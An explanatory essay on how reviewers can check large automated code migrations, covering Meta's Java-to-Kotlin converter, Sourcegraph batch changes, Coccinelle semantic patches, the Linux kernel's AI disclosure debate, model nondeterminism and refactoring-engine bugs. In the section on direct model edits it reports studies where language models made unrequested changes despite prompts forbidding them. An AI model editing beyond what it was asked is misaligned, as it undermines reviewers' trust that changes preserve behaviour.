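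JetBrains, the company that created Kotlin, makes a converter named J2K, which programmers start by clicking a button in their editor. Meta's engineers would have had to click it almost 100,000 times and wait a couple of minutes each time, which comes to more than 3,000 hours. They made the converter headless instead, so that it runs on a server without the editor's window, and built a tool around it, the Kotlinator. Each conversion has six phases:

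1. The Kotlinator builds the Java code, so that later phases can find out what each name refers to.
2. About 50 rules prepare the Java for translation, for example by marking values that may be missing.
3. J2K translates the Java into Kotlin.
4. About 150 rules correct the Kotlin and adapt it to Meta's own frameworks.
5. Linters, programs that look for suspicious patterns, repair what they can.
6. The Kotlinator builds the result, reads the compiler's error messages and applies known fixes.

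All this takes about 30 minutes, longer than the button did, but nobody has to wait for it. Most of the rules work on syntax trees. When a rule cannot determine a type, it makes no edit, even if the file then fails to build. Meta's engineers prefer an obvious build failure to a wrong edit that might go unnoticed.

The rules accumulated over several years. InfoQ (2022) quotes Meta's description of the early routine: engineers ran the script on a module, checked whether the result compiled and passed its tests, and wrote a new automatic fix if it didn't. They repaired the program instead of its output, so each fix also helped with later files. The drawback is that the program now has well over 200 steps. A colleague could read the logger codemod in a minute, but nobody who receives one translated file will read the Kotlinator first.

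### What a Codemod Service diff shows

Two of the engineers, Eve Matthaey and Jocelyn Luizzi, describe the reviewer's side in an interview transcribed in Meta's *Translating Java to Kotlin* (2026). An engineer gives Meta's Codemod Service a transformation and criteria for choosing files. The service typically runs once a day, when it takes perhaps 200 matching files, transforms them and posts the results as diffs. If a file still doesn't build after all the automatic fixes, the service produces no diff for it and tries again on a later run.

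The service sends each diff to an owner of the code, or to someone it judges to be a relevant reviewer, who finds it in the same queue as diffs from colleagues. The reviewer sees the old Java beside the new Kotlin and can accept or reject the change. If they accept it, the service updates it with other people's changes and submits it. The automatic tests run as they would for any other change. The interviewer, Pascal Hartig, sees an advantage in treating these diffs like any others, because a change that later crashes an app has an ordinary record of where it came from. Google's Rosie sends out shards in much the same way.

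A reviewer can find some faults by reading such a diff closely. Suppose the Java code does something only when an account exists and is inactive:

```kotlin
// Java: if (account != null && !account.isActive)
if (account?.isActive != true)    // wrong
if (account?.isActive == false)   // right
```

The first Kotlin version also runs when there is no account, because a missing value is not equal to `true`. Meta lists this among the faults its engineers learned about through bad experiences. The two versions look so similar that a tired reviewer could easily accept either.

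Other faults don't appear in the diff at all. Both languages use `null` for a missing value, and a program that tries to use `null` as if it were an object crashes. In Kotlin the type `String` promises that the value is never `null`, and `String?` allows it to be. Here is a method in Java, followed by a plausible translation:

```java
void recordVisit(String user) {
    visits += 1;
}
```

```kotlin
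fun recordVisit(user: String) {
    visits += 1
}
```

The Java method never uses `user`, so a caller can safely pass `null`. The Kotlin compiler adds a hidden null check at the start of the translated method, so the same call crashes the app. A reviewer who compares the two versions line by line will find nothing wrong, because the fault depends on a Java caller in another file. A Kotlin caller that passes `null` would fail to build, so the danger shrinks as the migration advances. Meta's engineers hadn't looked at the compiler's output when they started, and Matthaey says they broke a lot of things before they understood this.

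Meta's engineers mostly dealt with the problem outside the review. The Kotlinator now checks for clues such as the unused parameter above and translates the type as `String?` when the clues are inconclusive. More than a dozen separate codemods search the remaining Java for values that lack a "may be null" label, and a plugin records which values are `null` while an app runs. Meta asks reviewers to focus on any new `!!`, which makes Kotlin crash if a value is `null`. In `foo!!.name` the operator does no harm, since the Java version would have crashed there too. But `someJavaMethod(foo!!)` may add a crash where Java would have passed the `null` along.

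Changes to the Kotlinator caused a less obvious problem. Matthaey recalls that the team first allowed too few values to be `null` and then a great many. An interface, a set of methods that many classes promise to provide, might now have a hundred implementations, half of which allow a method to return `null` and half of which don't. Kotlin's compiler is much stricter about such disagreements than Meta's Java checker was. Luizzi had just finished repairing one interface with over 400 uses, for which she and some contractors had to change nearly every file several times. Editing a codemod can change its output for the same input, so in a migration that lasts years, a reviewer who read last month's edits knows little about those an older version made.

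People also introduce faults when they tidy the output. Meta has found that letting a program make the most delicate edits is often safer. Its Kotlinator shortens correct but long chains of null checks, because a developer shortening them by hand might accidentally drop a "not".

By December 2024 Meta had shipped more than 40,000 conversions, and more than half of its Android Java was gone. In an interview released in February 2025, Matthaey put the migration at over 70 per cent of its goal (Meta, 2025). Neither account includes a fault rate. Matthaey says she once broke search in Facebook Marketplace over a holiday weekend, and Hartig remembers a run of incident reports about crashes after conversions. Those diffs had presumably passed their tests and a human reviewer, so the owner's approval gave little protection against such faults.

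The same team deletes dead code, which no app uses any more, and Matthaey says this also takes a while. As with `null`, these deletions are hard to review because the diff shows the deleted code but not whether anything else in the codebase still needs it.

### Sourcegraph and separate repositories

Meta's Android apps share one repository, as nearly all of Google's code does, but many companies have hundreds of them on a code host such as GitHub. Sourcegraph's Batch Changes makes one change across all of them from a single file, the batch specification. For the logger example it might look like this:

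```yaml
version: 2
name: logger-warn-to-warning
description: Replace the deprecated logger.warn method

on:
  - repositoriesMatchingQuery: content:"logger.warn(" lang:python

steps:
  - run: |
      find . -name '*.py' -exec \
        sed -i 's/\blogger\.warn(/logger.warning(/g' {} +
    container: python:3.12

changesetTemplate:
  title: Replace deprecated logger.warn
  body: Python deprecated this method in version 3.3.
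  branch: batch-changes/logger-warn
  commit:
    message: Replace logger.warn with logger.warning
```

The query under `on` searches the company's code and selects every repository with a match. The `steps` are commands, in this case a plain text substitution, and each runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the software it needs. According to Sourcegraph, its command-line tool downloads a copy of each repository, starts the containers and runs the steps. If the steps change any files, the tool combines the changes with the template to describe a changeset, Sourcegraph's general name for a pull request or its equivalent. The author gets a link to a preview and clicks "Apply" to publish the changesets on the code hosts.

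The query can be wrong in the same two ways as a codemod, but the consequences differ. The query in *sourcegraph batch changes example* (javigomez, 2022) is meant to select repositories whose automated jobs need to move to a new kind of machine. It looks for configuration files that contain `runs-on:` but not `-ephemeral`, the ending of the new machines' names. Nearly every file that defines such a job contains `runs-on:`, so the query will also select repositories that need no change. This is harmless if the steps change nothing there, because no pull request follows. The query misses a file with two jobs if only one has been moved, because the file contains both strings. If no other file in the repository matches, the steps never run there and nobody receives a diff that might reveal the omission.

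The result can also depend on details that aren't in the script. According to Sourcegraph's *Batch Spec YAML Reference*, version 2 of the format treats queries as keyword searches by default and version 1 did not, so the same query may select different repositories under each. Sourcegraph also says that the tool downloads a container image only if the engineer's machine doesn't already have it. Two engineers with different copies of an image called `python:3.12` could therefore get different edits from the same specification, although they almost certainly wouldn't for a substitution this simple. A run also skips any repository that contains a `.batchignore` file, unless the author sets an option listed in Sourcegraph's *src batch remote*.

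A repository's owner sees an ordinary pull request with a title, a description and a diff. With the specification above, the owner would have to infer the substitution from its results. The author could easily paste the `sed` command into `body` so that the owner could run it on their own copy, but the format doesn't require the author to include it. Only the author, who looks through the preview, can notice that one repository's diff is unlike the others.

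Splitting code across repositories also leaves approval to each repository's owners, because no single system holds the ownership rules for all the code, as one does at Google. Each repository on a code host usually has its own required reviewers, tests and list of people who may merge changes. Sourcegraph can open a pull request in every repository, but it cannot give an approval that a repository's rules reserve for its owners. A company could create a global approver by giving one account the right to approve changes everywhere, but somebody would have to set that up in every repository and keep it up to date.

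Much of the author's work therefore comes after the edits are made. Sourcegraph's *Batch Changes strategy* uses the number of merged changesets as the product's key measure of success, and says that users have to spend time following up with the owners of each repository, more so for larger changes. The product helps by showing the tests, reviews and merge status of every changeset in one place, according to Sourcegraph's *Change code everywhere with a single declarative file*. A similar tool would have helped the volunteers of Operation RoseHub send out their edits, but they would still have had to wait for 2,600 answers.

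A step can be almost any command that runs in a container, so an engineer could also write one that sends each file to a language model. The specification would look much the same, but a reviewer could no longer tell from it what the edits should be. The command in the description would be a prompt, and each owner would have to check the model's direct edits alone.

### Semantic patches in the Linux kernel

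The Linux kernel has one main repository but many maintainers. Its developers use Coccinelle, a tool whose rules look like the diffs they already read. Julia Lawall, Gilles Muller and their colleagues began work on it in 2006 to help move device drivers from one version of Linux to the next, according to Lawall's 2018 slides on *Coccinelle*, and first released it in 2008.

A rule in Coccinelle, known as a semantic patch, is a diff in which some names stand for any piece of code. Lawall and Muller (2018), in *Coccinelle*, a later set of slides, illustrate the need for it with a change to a video driver. The driver asked for memory with `kmalloc`, which returns whatever data was there before, and cleared it separately. The function `kzalloc` does both at once. A semantic patch for this change might read:

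```diff
@@
expression x, size, flags;
statement S;
@@
- x = kmalloc(size, flags);
+ x = kzalloc(size, flags);
  if (x == NULL) S
- memset(x, 0, size);
```

The lines between the `@@` signs declare that `x`, `size` and `flags` can be any expressions and `S` any statement. Below them, a minus marks code to remove, a plus marks code to add, and an unmarked line must be present but is left unchanged. In the driver, `x` would match the variable `fh` and `size` would match `sizeof(struct zoran_fh)`. Coccinelle ignores differences in spacing and treats `x == NULL` and `!x` as equivalent, so the rule also matches the driver's `if (!fh)`.

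A kernel developer can judge this rule without learning much about Coccinelle. Because `size` occurs twice, the rule applies only where the code clears exactly as much memory as it requested, as it should. It will miss a driver that writes the same size as `sizeof(*fh)` the second time, but that driver will keep its old, working code. If the author had added a line with `...`, Coccinelle's sign for any code in between, just before the `memset`, the rule would match more drivers, but also one that stores something in the memory first and relies on `memset` to erase it. A reviewer would be much more likely to notice that danger in one line of the rule than to spot the one affected driver among hundreds of correct edits.

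Coccinelle also reads C differently from Google's ClangMR, which works from the commands that compile each file. The kernel has thousands of options, and the preprocessor removes code that the chosen options don't need before compilation. According to QCon London's *Coccinelle*, the summary of a talk by Lawall, the tool doesn't depend on the preprocessor, so a rule can reach code under every configuration. That includes drivers for hardware the rule's author doesn't own and code that their own build may leave out. Tests on the author's machine don't cover those edits, so the rule itself matters more as evidence.

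Authors customarily copy the semantic patch into the commit message. Any maintainer can then read it, save it to a file and run it on their own copy of the kernel:

```
spatch --sp-file kzalloc.cocci --dir drivers/media --in-place
```

If the result is identical to the submitted diff, the maintainer knows that the rule made every edit. If other developers have changed the files in the meantime, the maintainer can discard the old diff and use the new one. The semantic patches that come with the kernel need version 1.0.0-rc11 or later of the tool, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Coccinelle*, which describes using them both to detect bad patterns and to change them.

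Lawall and Muller studied ten years of this practice in a 2018 conference paper. They counted over 6,000 kernel commits that resulted from Coccinelle, and the summary of Lawall's March 2020 talk gives more than 7,000. The slides group the commits by whether they came from the tool's developers, interns, a dedicated user, an automatic testing service, kernel maintainers or others. Lawall and Muller attribute the tool's acceptance largely to rules that developers can write in terms of the code itself. That is credible, though they built the tool and have an interest in the explanation. The count shows that maintainers accepted many such changes over a long period, but not how many edits were wrong. Later studies of faults after kernel-wide rewrites are better evidence on that.

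### The kernel's rules for scripts and prompts

In January 2026 the Linux kernel's developers wrote down what they expect from contributors who use tools. Hansen (2026), who added the document, says it contains no new rules and only clarifies old expectations. The commit message sums up these expectations as "Please show your work".

*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, covers contributions in which a tool, such as a Coccinelle script or a chatbot, wrote a meaningful part. Purely mechanical changes such as renaming a variable are exempt. For everything else, contributors should say which tools they used, which parts of the content those tools affected and how they tested the result. They should also provide the input, meaning the source of a Coccinelle script or, if a short set of prompts produced most of the code, the prompts. After a longer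 session with a model, a summary of the prompts is enough.

The Linux kernel project asks contributors for both the script and the prompt and treats them alike, but they help a reviewer in different ways. A maintainer who reruns a semantic patch can confirm the whole diff without reading it. One who reruns a prompt will probably get different code, so the rerun is little help in judging whether the submitted code is right. The prompt does show what the contributor wanted, which can help a reviewer notice when the code does something else.

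The document also allows maintainers to suggest a better prompt instead of specific corrections. Suggesting a better rule works well for a semantic patch, because the author can correct the rule, rerun it and see exactly which edits changed. A new prompt may fix the fault the maintainer noticed but also change code that was fine, so the maintainer has to start reading again.

The Linux kernel documentation on coding assistants is stricter. It forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code, and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code. This is ordinary good practice for a small patch. But if a model directly edited thousands of files, someone would have to read every line, and large-scale changes are meant to avoid that work. The kernel's guidelines on generated content ask submitters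 of scripted changes to understand their entire submission, and a person can arguably do that by understanding the script. If a model wrote a semantic patch, the reviewer would want that patch much more than the prompt behind it, and the submitter would have only a few lines of AI-generated code to review.

The kernel has had more trouble getting contributors to disclose their tools. The document on coding assistants called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the model and any analysis tools, such as Coccinelle. In July, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal to replace the model's name with "LLM", since the name was free advertising for its maker. He said at least one maintainer was deleting the lines. Corbet counted 706 commits with the line in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent, and argued that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

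The kernel's senior maintainers agreed in October 2026 to drop the requirement to disclose AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays a count of 1,884 disclosure lines among the 18,533 changes in the next version, roughly 10 per cent, although one maintainer guessed that about 90 per cent of contributors used language models. Torvalds argued that contributors have to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Kernel developer Laurent Pinchart objected that people learn from a policy what the project expects, even if some of them ignore it. On 16 October, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal.

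Maintainers still want the information. In a discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list about removing the requirement, two developers said they used it to decide how to review a patch, and one also used it to decide how soon. The suggestion at the October meeting was to put it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. That helps the reviewer but not necessarily later readers, because a cover letter often stays in the mailing list's archive, while the commit message enters the repository with the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that when defects appear nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model introduced them. A line on one patch in ten would not have been a reliable way to tell either. For a scripted change, though, anyone who finds a faulty edit years later can find the rule that made it, the semantic patch, in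 the commit message and use it to look for others.

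## Why checking a script can replace checking its output

The case for checking a codemod instead of its output depends on four premises:

1. A codemod makes the same edit wherever the same pattern occurs, so one faulty example reveals every fault of that pattern.
2. Its rules are short enough for a reviewer to read.
3. Its author can correct a rule and run the codemod again.
4. Its edits should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

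### What thirty edits can show

Suppose a codemod makes 10,000 edits that fall into ten equally common patterns, and it handles one pattern wrongly. Each randomly drawn edit has a 90 per cent chance of coming from one of the nine correct patterns, so a reviewer who checks thirty random edits has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9^30) of missing the fault. A reviewer who finds it can fix all 1,000 affected sites by correcting the rule once.

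Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 edits are faulty and a reviewer samples thirty. The sample is equally likely to contain a fault whether the faulty edits share a cause or have nothing in common, and on average it contains three. If the faults are unrelated, the reviewer fixes those three and 997 remain. The uniformity of a codemod therefore matters mostly after somebody has found a fault, because correcting the script can then fix every edit with the same fault.

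Uniformity also makes a sample with no faults more informative. If the edits fall into ten equally common patterns, each entirely right or entirely wrong, the share of faulty edits is either zero or at least 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, a random sample of thirty edits would contain no faults only about 4 per cent of the time. If faults are scattered instead, 2 per cent of all edits could be wrong and a sample of thirty would still contain no faults about 55 per cent of the time.

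Real codemods don't have ten equal patterns. The calculation gives the conditions under which thirty edits are enough, but not how often those conditions hold.

### Where the argument fails for scripts

If one more pattern covers only ten of the 10,000 sites, thirty random edits will miss it about 97 per cent of the time. The reviewer can do better by grouping the edits, as in the logger example, and opening one from each group, but only if the groups are based on whatever causes the fault. If a company's own class also has instances called `logger`, the edits involving it would end up in the largest group, among thousands of correct edits. A faulty edit is therefore reason to distrust its whole pattern, while a correct one is evidence only about sites that resemble it in every way that matters.

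Rules can also be too complex to read. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, argue that reviewing every piece of code a model touches is impractical, and that the model should write rewriting rules instead. Their rules average 34.4 lines, which a colleague can read in a few minutes. But in a codemod as long as Meta's Kotlinator, each step works on the output of the ones before it, so a reader could approve every step and still miss a fault in how two of them combine. Some tasks also lead to more complex rules. Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, found that small local edits fit general, reusable rules much better than edits that span several statements or a whole function. Because a codemod makes its changes uniformly, a reviewer who can't read the rules can still check the output by pattern,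 but has to guess the patterns.

Some edits depend on facts outside the file. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration in which each Python program had to declare the packages it needs. A program's source code names the modules it imports, but the package that supplies a module may have a different name. For example, `PIL` comes from `pillow` and `yaml` from `PyYAML`. If the migration chooses the wrong package, the program still builds and passes the automatic checks, then fails when somebody runs it. Bloomberg's groups of production machines also have different versions of the same packages installed, so a version range that works on one group can break on another.

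Two files with identical text can need different edits. A rule that uses only the text will make the same edit in both and get one wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the correct file will miss the error. Bloomberg's engineers addressed this by also using production records, such as which modules each program loads. They consider these records essential, though they ran no controlled comparison with and without them.

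Correcting the codemod and rerunning it repairs all 1,000 sites only while the author can still discard the old edits. Once the shards are in the repository, the old pattern is gone. If the text substitution has already turned `warnings.warn` into `warnings.warning`, a corrected rule that looks for `logger.warn` will not fix the broken line. The author then has to undo the edits or write a second codemod, which is another reason to submit shards gradually.

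When a change is meant to preserve behaviour, the reviewer can judge all 10,000 edits by one standard, without knowing what any of the programs are for. Wright reports that most large-scale changes at Google have almost no effect on what the software does, though in principle the process isn't limited to such changes. When a migration is meant to alter behaviour, for example by moving to a library that handles errors differently, somebody has to decide what each program should now do, and the answer may vary from site to site.

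### Direct model edits at similar sites

*Using LLMs for Library Migration* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 314 real migrations from one Python library to another. One file moved from `requests` to `aiohttp`, two libraries for communicating with web servers. The model made three of the four required changes correctly, but in the fourth it wrote `get`, which asks a server for data, where the program needed `post`, which sends data. A codemod that confused the two would have done so at every `post`, so a reviewer who found one case would have known about the rest. The model's error suggests that it can make this mistake but doesn't show where else the model made it, and a reviewer could not have predicted the error from the three correct edits.

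The prompt in that experiment told the models not to refactor, reformat, optimise or make any unrelated change, but in the same file the model added new error handling and swapped two variables. In an example from *LintEval* (2026), a model asked to fix one unused variable in a 15-line function rewrote the whole function in 42 lines. The tests passed and the original warning disappeared, but the new code raised three others. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) audited 100 correct repairs, chosen because they had changed far more text than necessary, and judged that 79 contained edits with no purpose. Because of how the repairs were chosen, the figure does not measure how common the problem is, but it does show that most of the extra changes were not just another good way to make the repair. Unrequested edits like these weaken the premise that behaviour stays the same. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings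 Ripple* (2026) cites earlier work that found no grounds for assuming this merely because a model calls its change a refactoring.

### Repeated runs and temperature zero

A language model writes a piece of a word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable piece, so the same input should always give the same output.

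In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

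Rounding and server load can together change a language model's output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chips add. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and everything after that word may change too.

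Engineers can remove this variation by always doing the additions in the same order. With that change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts, though in a separate speed test the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for its own version. A company that runs its own model could probably accept that slowdown for a migration, but one that rents a model has to rely on the vendor to offer this option.

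Some models reproduce the same code far more consistently than others. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked models to write the same data structure repeatedly at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 returned the same Python file in all 50 runs, while Mistral Medium returned 50 different ones. Files that differ can still all work. In ten runs of a Rust version, Claude Opus 4.6 produced six variants, and all of them passed all 28 tests. But only 31 of Mistral Medium's 50 Rust files compiled. This was one small task written from scratch, so it is weak evidence about edits to existing code.

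Islam and colleagues ran each migration ten times and found that two runs on the same file differed, on average, by 4.0 to 6.8 per cent of the file's lines, depending on the model. *MigrateLib* (2025) describes the same kind of comparison at temperature zero, with nearly identical results. Islam and colleagues considered the variation small enough to evaluate just one run. For a reviewer it may not be small, because the percentage is a share of the whole file and a migration leaves most lines unchanged. In a 200-line file with ten lines to migrate, a 5 per cent difference is ten lines, as many as the migration needs to change.

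An average can also stay steady while individual results change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 requirements. About 96 per cent of the test cases were valid in each run, but for ten requirements the number of valid cases changed between runs. The 96 per cent would reassure someone deciding whether to use the model, but a reviewer needs to know which cases are wrong.

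For a reviewer, a new version of a model is a new tool. When Jacopin gave several models a prompt that contained tests, three successive versions of Claude Opus wrote correct Rust code but left out all 28 tests, and the next version kept them all. Corchero and colleagues changed models partway through their project and warn that a pipeline becomes fragile when it leaves too much to a model whose behaviour may change. In an earlier campaign, they stopped using a model to categorise packages because it could put the same package in different categories on different runs, and looked the categories up in a fixed registry instead.

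### Reviewing the prompt

Some engineers propose reviewing the prompt, since it is short and all the edits come from it. *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* describes teams that keep prompts under version control, fix the prompt before the code when something goes wrong, and change the reviewer's task from "spot the bug" to "check the intent". jmmcd, in *deterministic ai code workflows when*, compares this to the arrival of compilers, after which programmers stopped reading machine code. Brooker (2026) expects programmers to write specifications instead of code, and claims that the variation in models' output "isn't actually a big deal" but leaves the argument to a later post.

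Reviewing the prompt can help catch a wrong instruction before it affects 10,000 sites. But the prompt alone doesn't determine the edits, even if the model runs deterministically, because the text around each site is also part of the input. Deterministic inference produces the same edit each time the model is given the same file, so a maintainer could rerun the model to confirm that it made the submitted diff. Two similar files may still receive different edits, so setting the temperature to zero doesn't let a reviewer infer from thirty correct edits that the rest are right.

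The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. Two versions of a compiler often produce different machine code from the same program, but programmers rarely mind because the language definition determines what the machine code must do. An instruction to replace a deprecated logger method leaves open whether the model may also reword the message. An author can close such gaps with a more detailed specification, as *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends, but the more exact the specification, the more it resembles a set of rules that a program could apply. The prompt may also be no shorter than a codemod, as Bloomberg's templates for its Python migration are 500 or 600 lines each.

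Brooker's claim is most plausible where good tests cover every edited line. If all possible outputs pass tests that check everything that matters, as Claude Opus 4.6's six variants did for one data structure, it makes little difference which one the model writes. But in a large codebase, many of the 10,000 sites will have no such tests.

### Whether a model's errors also follow patterns

Defenders of direct model edits fairly argue that models can handle cases no rule covers, such as the logger named `_LOG`, so they may leave fewer faults to find. There is some evidence for this outside programming. *EditPropBench* (2026) changed a fact in a scientific manuscript and asked models to update every sentence that depended on it. The best model got about 70 per cent right in the hard cases, which find-and-replace could not solve.

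A model's errors may also cluster by pattern, as a codemod's do. When Cummins and colleagues had a model edit short Python programs directly, the precision of its edits ranged from 0.34 for one kind of change to 0.91 for another. They counted an edit as precise only if it matched the expected output, so some of the low scores may reflect acceptable alternatives. Islam and colleagues' models did well on most kinds of change but poorly when a call's arguments had to change in value or type. A reviewer who knew this could concentrate on the arguments.

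Repeated runs give further evidence that the errors have causes in the code. *What a diff makes* (2025) reports using a model to update TyphoidSim, a program that needed 220 changes. The first run got 104 right, and four runs combined got 131 right. If each run had failed at random sites, the four together should have got about 200 right, but the model kept failing at many of the same sites. This shows that some sites are hard for the model, but not that similar sites fail together.

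In the few comparisons of similar sites, results varied among sites with the same pattern. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) tested several models and prompts on nine methods that broke the same rule, which requires programmers to combine nested `if` statements. All the approaches fixed four of the nine methods, and at least one approach fixed seven. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the models are older, but a codemod would normally have fixed all the methods that matched its pattern or failed on all of them in the same way.

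Partial clustering of errors still helps the reviewer. Suppose that in the ten-pattern example a model handles nine patterns correctly and gets the tenth wrong half the time, which makes 500 faulty edits. A random sample of thirty edits would miss the problem about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the codemod. A reviewer who found it could narrow the search from 10,000 sites to 1,000, but would have to read all 1,000 because half are fine. Rerunning the model with a better prompt would produce 1,000 new edits to check.

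Bloomberg's engineers avoided much of this in another migration, which moved C++ projects from an internal build system to CMake, a widely used one. According to Corchero and colleagues, the model reads the old build file and lists its sources, libraries and settings in a fixed format, and templates turn the list into the new file. As with a codemod, the engineers can fix a template bug in one place for all repositories, though the model can still leave something off the list. This design was possible because the old build files follow a well-defined format. One group of projects was so uniform that the engineers converted it with a fixed program and no model.

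## Bugs in rewriting tools and how far they spread

Many code editors contain a refactoring engine, which makes behaviour-preserving edits on command, such as renaming a method everywhere a program uses it. Like a codemod, the engine follows fixed rules. Before editing, it also checks preconditions, for example that the class doesn't already have a method with the new name, and refuses the edit or warns the programmer if one fails. Researchers have tested these engines since at least 2007, so there is more public evidence about their faults than about faults in companies' own codemods.

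### Testing refactoring engines

Eclipse 3.2, a widely used Java editor, had more than 2,600 tests of its refactorings. Programmers normally write such tests by hand, so the tests cover only situations somebody thought of. *Automated Testing of Refactoring Engines* (Daniel, Dig and colleagues, 2007) describes ASTGen, a tool that generates the test programs. A tester specifies the ingredients of a program, such as a class with a field (a stored value) and a method that refers to it. ASTGen then writes every combination the specification allows, often thousands of small programs, and the refactoring engine refactors each one.

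Daniel and colleagues used several test oracles to decide whether each result was correct. The simplest checks that the refactored program compiles. Another renames an item from A to B and back, which should restore the original program. They also refactored the same programs in Eclipse and a rival editor, NetBeans, and compared the results.

The comparison exposed a fault in Encapsulate Field, a refactoring that replaces direct uses of a field with calls to methods that read or set it. NetBeans did not replace the field use in `(new A().f) = 0` because of the parentheses. The program still compiled, but if somebody later added a check to the setting method, this line would bypass it. Eclipse changed a similar line, `super.f = 0`, to `getF() = 0`, which does not compile.

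Daniel and colleagues found nine bugs in Eclipse and ten in NetBeans. The project's University of Illinois page, *ASTGen*, lists 21 bug reports for Eclipse and 26 for NetBeans, two of them duplicates. Sixteen of the Eclipse report titles mention a compilation error and only one mentions changed behaviour.

Soares, Gheyi and Massoni (2013), in *Automated Behavioral Testing of Refactoring Engines*, looked harder for changed behaviour. Their generator, JDolly, writes every Java program it can build from a limited number of packages, classes, fields and methods. A second tool, SafeRefactor, finds the methods that have the same signature before and after the refactoring, spends two seconds generating random tests for them, and runs the tests on both versions. If the results differ, the refactoring has changed what the program does. One of the programs looked like this:

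```java
class A {
    int k() { return 1; }
}
class B extends A {
    int k() { return 2; }
    int m() { return super.k(); }   // returns 1
}
```

Eclipse's Pull Up Method moved `m` from `B` to `A` and changed `super.k()` to `this.k()`. The program compiled, but `m` now returned 2, because `this.k()` on an object of class `B` runs `B`'s version of `k`.

Soares and colleagues tested 29 refactorings in Eclipse, NetBeans and JRRT, a research engine whose developers had used formal methods to make it more correct. Across 153,444 transformations, they found 57 bugs that caused compilation errors and 63 that changed behaviour. JRRT's developers fixed all 20 of the bugs they accepted, and testing the repaired version then revealed 11 bugs.

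A single bug could cause many failures. Eclipse's Push Down Method produced 1,267 programs that did not compile, and Soares and colleagues traced them to two bugs by grouping compiler messages that were identical apart from the names in them. An engineer whose codemod breaks hundreds of files could sort the failures the same way.

JRRT's developers rejected four reports because they disagreed with Soares and colleagues about what counts as a bug. The developers considered only the calls a program actually contains, while Soares and colleagues assumed that anyone might call a public method. The developers' view is reasonable for a company that can see every caller in its own repository, but maintainers of a library with outside users need the stricter one.

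None of these counts measures how often an engine fails in ordinary use. JDolly's programs mostly have fewer than 15 lines, and its developers steered it towards features known to cause trouble, such as fields that hide one another. Researchers at the University of Illinois came closer to measuring a failure rate by applying Eclipse's refactorings throughout five real Java programs and three C programs. Refactorings failed in 1.4 per cent of the Java tasks and 7.5 per cent of the C tasks, and the researchers reported 77 and 43 new bugs respectively. They counted only crashes and compilation errors, so they would have missed refactorings that silently changed a program's behaviour.

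More recent work suggests that testing has not found all the bugs. In *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025), Wang and colleagues analyzed 518 bugs in Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA, another Java editor, and found 130 previously unknown bugs in the latest versions of these tools. In *PROGnosticator* (2026), Arafat and Nagy tested seven programs that translate source code and found 77 bugs, 64 of them new. These programs handle C, Go and JavaScript, but they are the same kind of tool Meta uses to turn Java into Kotlin.

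*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) draws on 226 reported refactoring bugs, of which 185 caused compilation errors and 41 (18 per cent) changed behaviour. The share that changed behaviour was just over half among the bugs that Soares and colleagues found with their behavioural tests. The two collections differ in other ways, but part of the gap probably comes from how people find bugs. A compiler reports a compilation error at once, whereas a programmer may never notice changed behaviour or may blame their own code for it.

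### How a plausible edit changes a program

Name capture happens when an edit introduces a name that already means something else at that place. Suppose a company renames its own function `warn` to `warning`, and one file contains this:

```python
from audit import warn

def report(disk, warning):
    warn(disk, warning)
```

A codemod that renames the function turns the last line into `warning(disk, warning)`. Inside `report`, however, `warning` is the parameter, so Python tries to call a string. One of Eclipse's bugs had the same cause. It renamed a private field to `f`, which hid an inherited field `f`, and the program stopped compiling because a subclass could not access the private field. If the new `f` had been accessible, the program would have compiled and read the wrong number.

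Evaluation order causes trouble when a rewrite moves expressions that do something as well as return a value. In this example, the new function takes its two arguments in the opposite order:

```python
copy(queue.pop(), queue.pop())      # copy(source, target)
copy_to(queue.pop(), queue.pop())   # copy_to(target, source)
```

The codemod correctly swaps the arguments, but they are identical, so the text of the call doesn't change. Python evaluates arguments from left to right, so the first item taken from the queue, which used to be the source, is now the target. JDolly could not have found a fault like this, because each method it generates contains only a return statement with no side effects.

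In languages such as C++ and Java, several functions can share a name, and the compiler chooses among these overloads by the types of the arguments. An edit that changes an argument's type can therefore change which function runs. Google's refused conversion of `NULL` to `nullptr` carries this risk:

```cpp
void record(long code);
void record(const char* message);

record(NULL);      // usually calls the first on 64-bit Linux
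record(nullptr);   // calls the second
```

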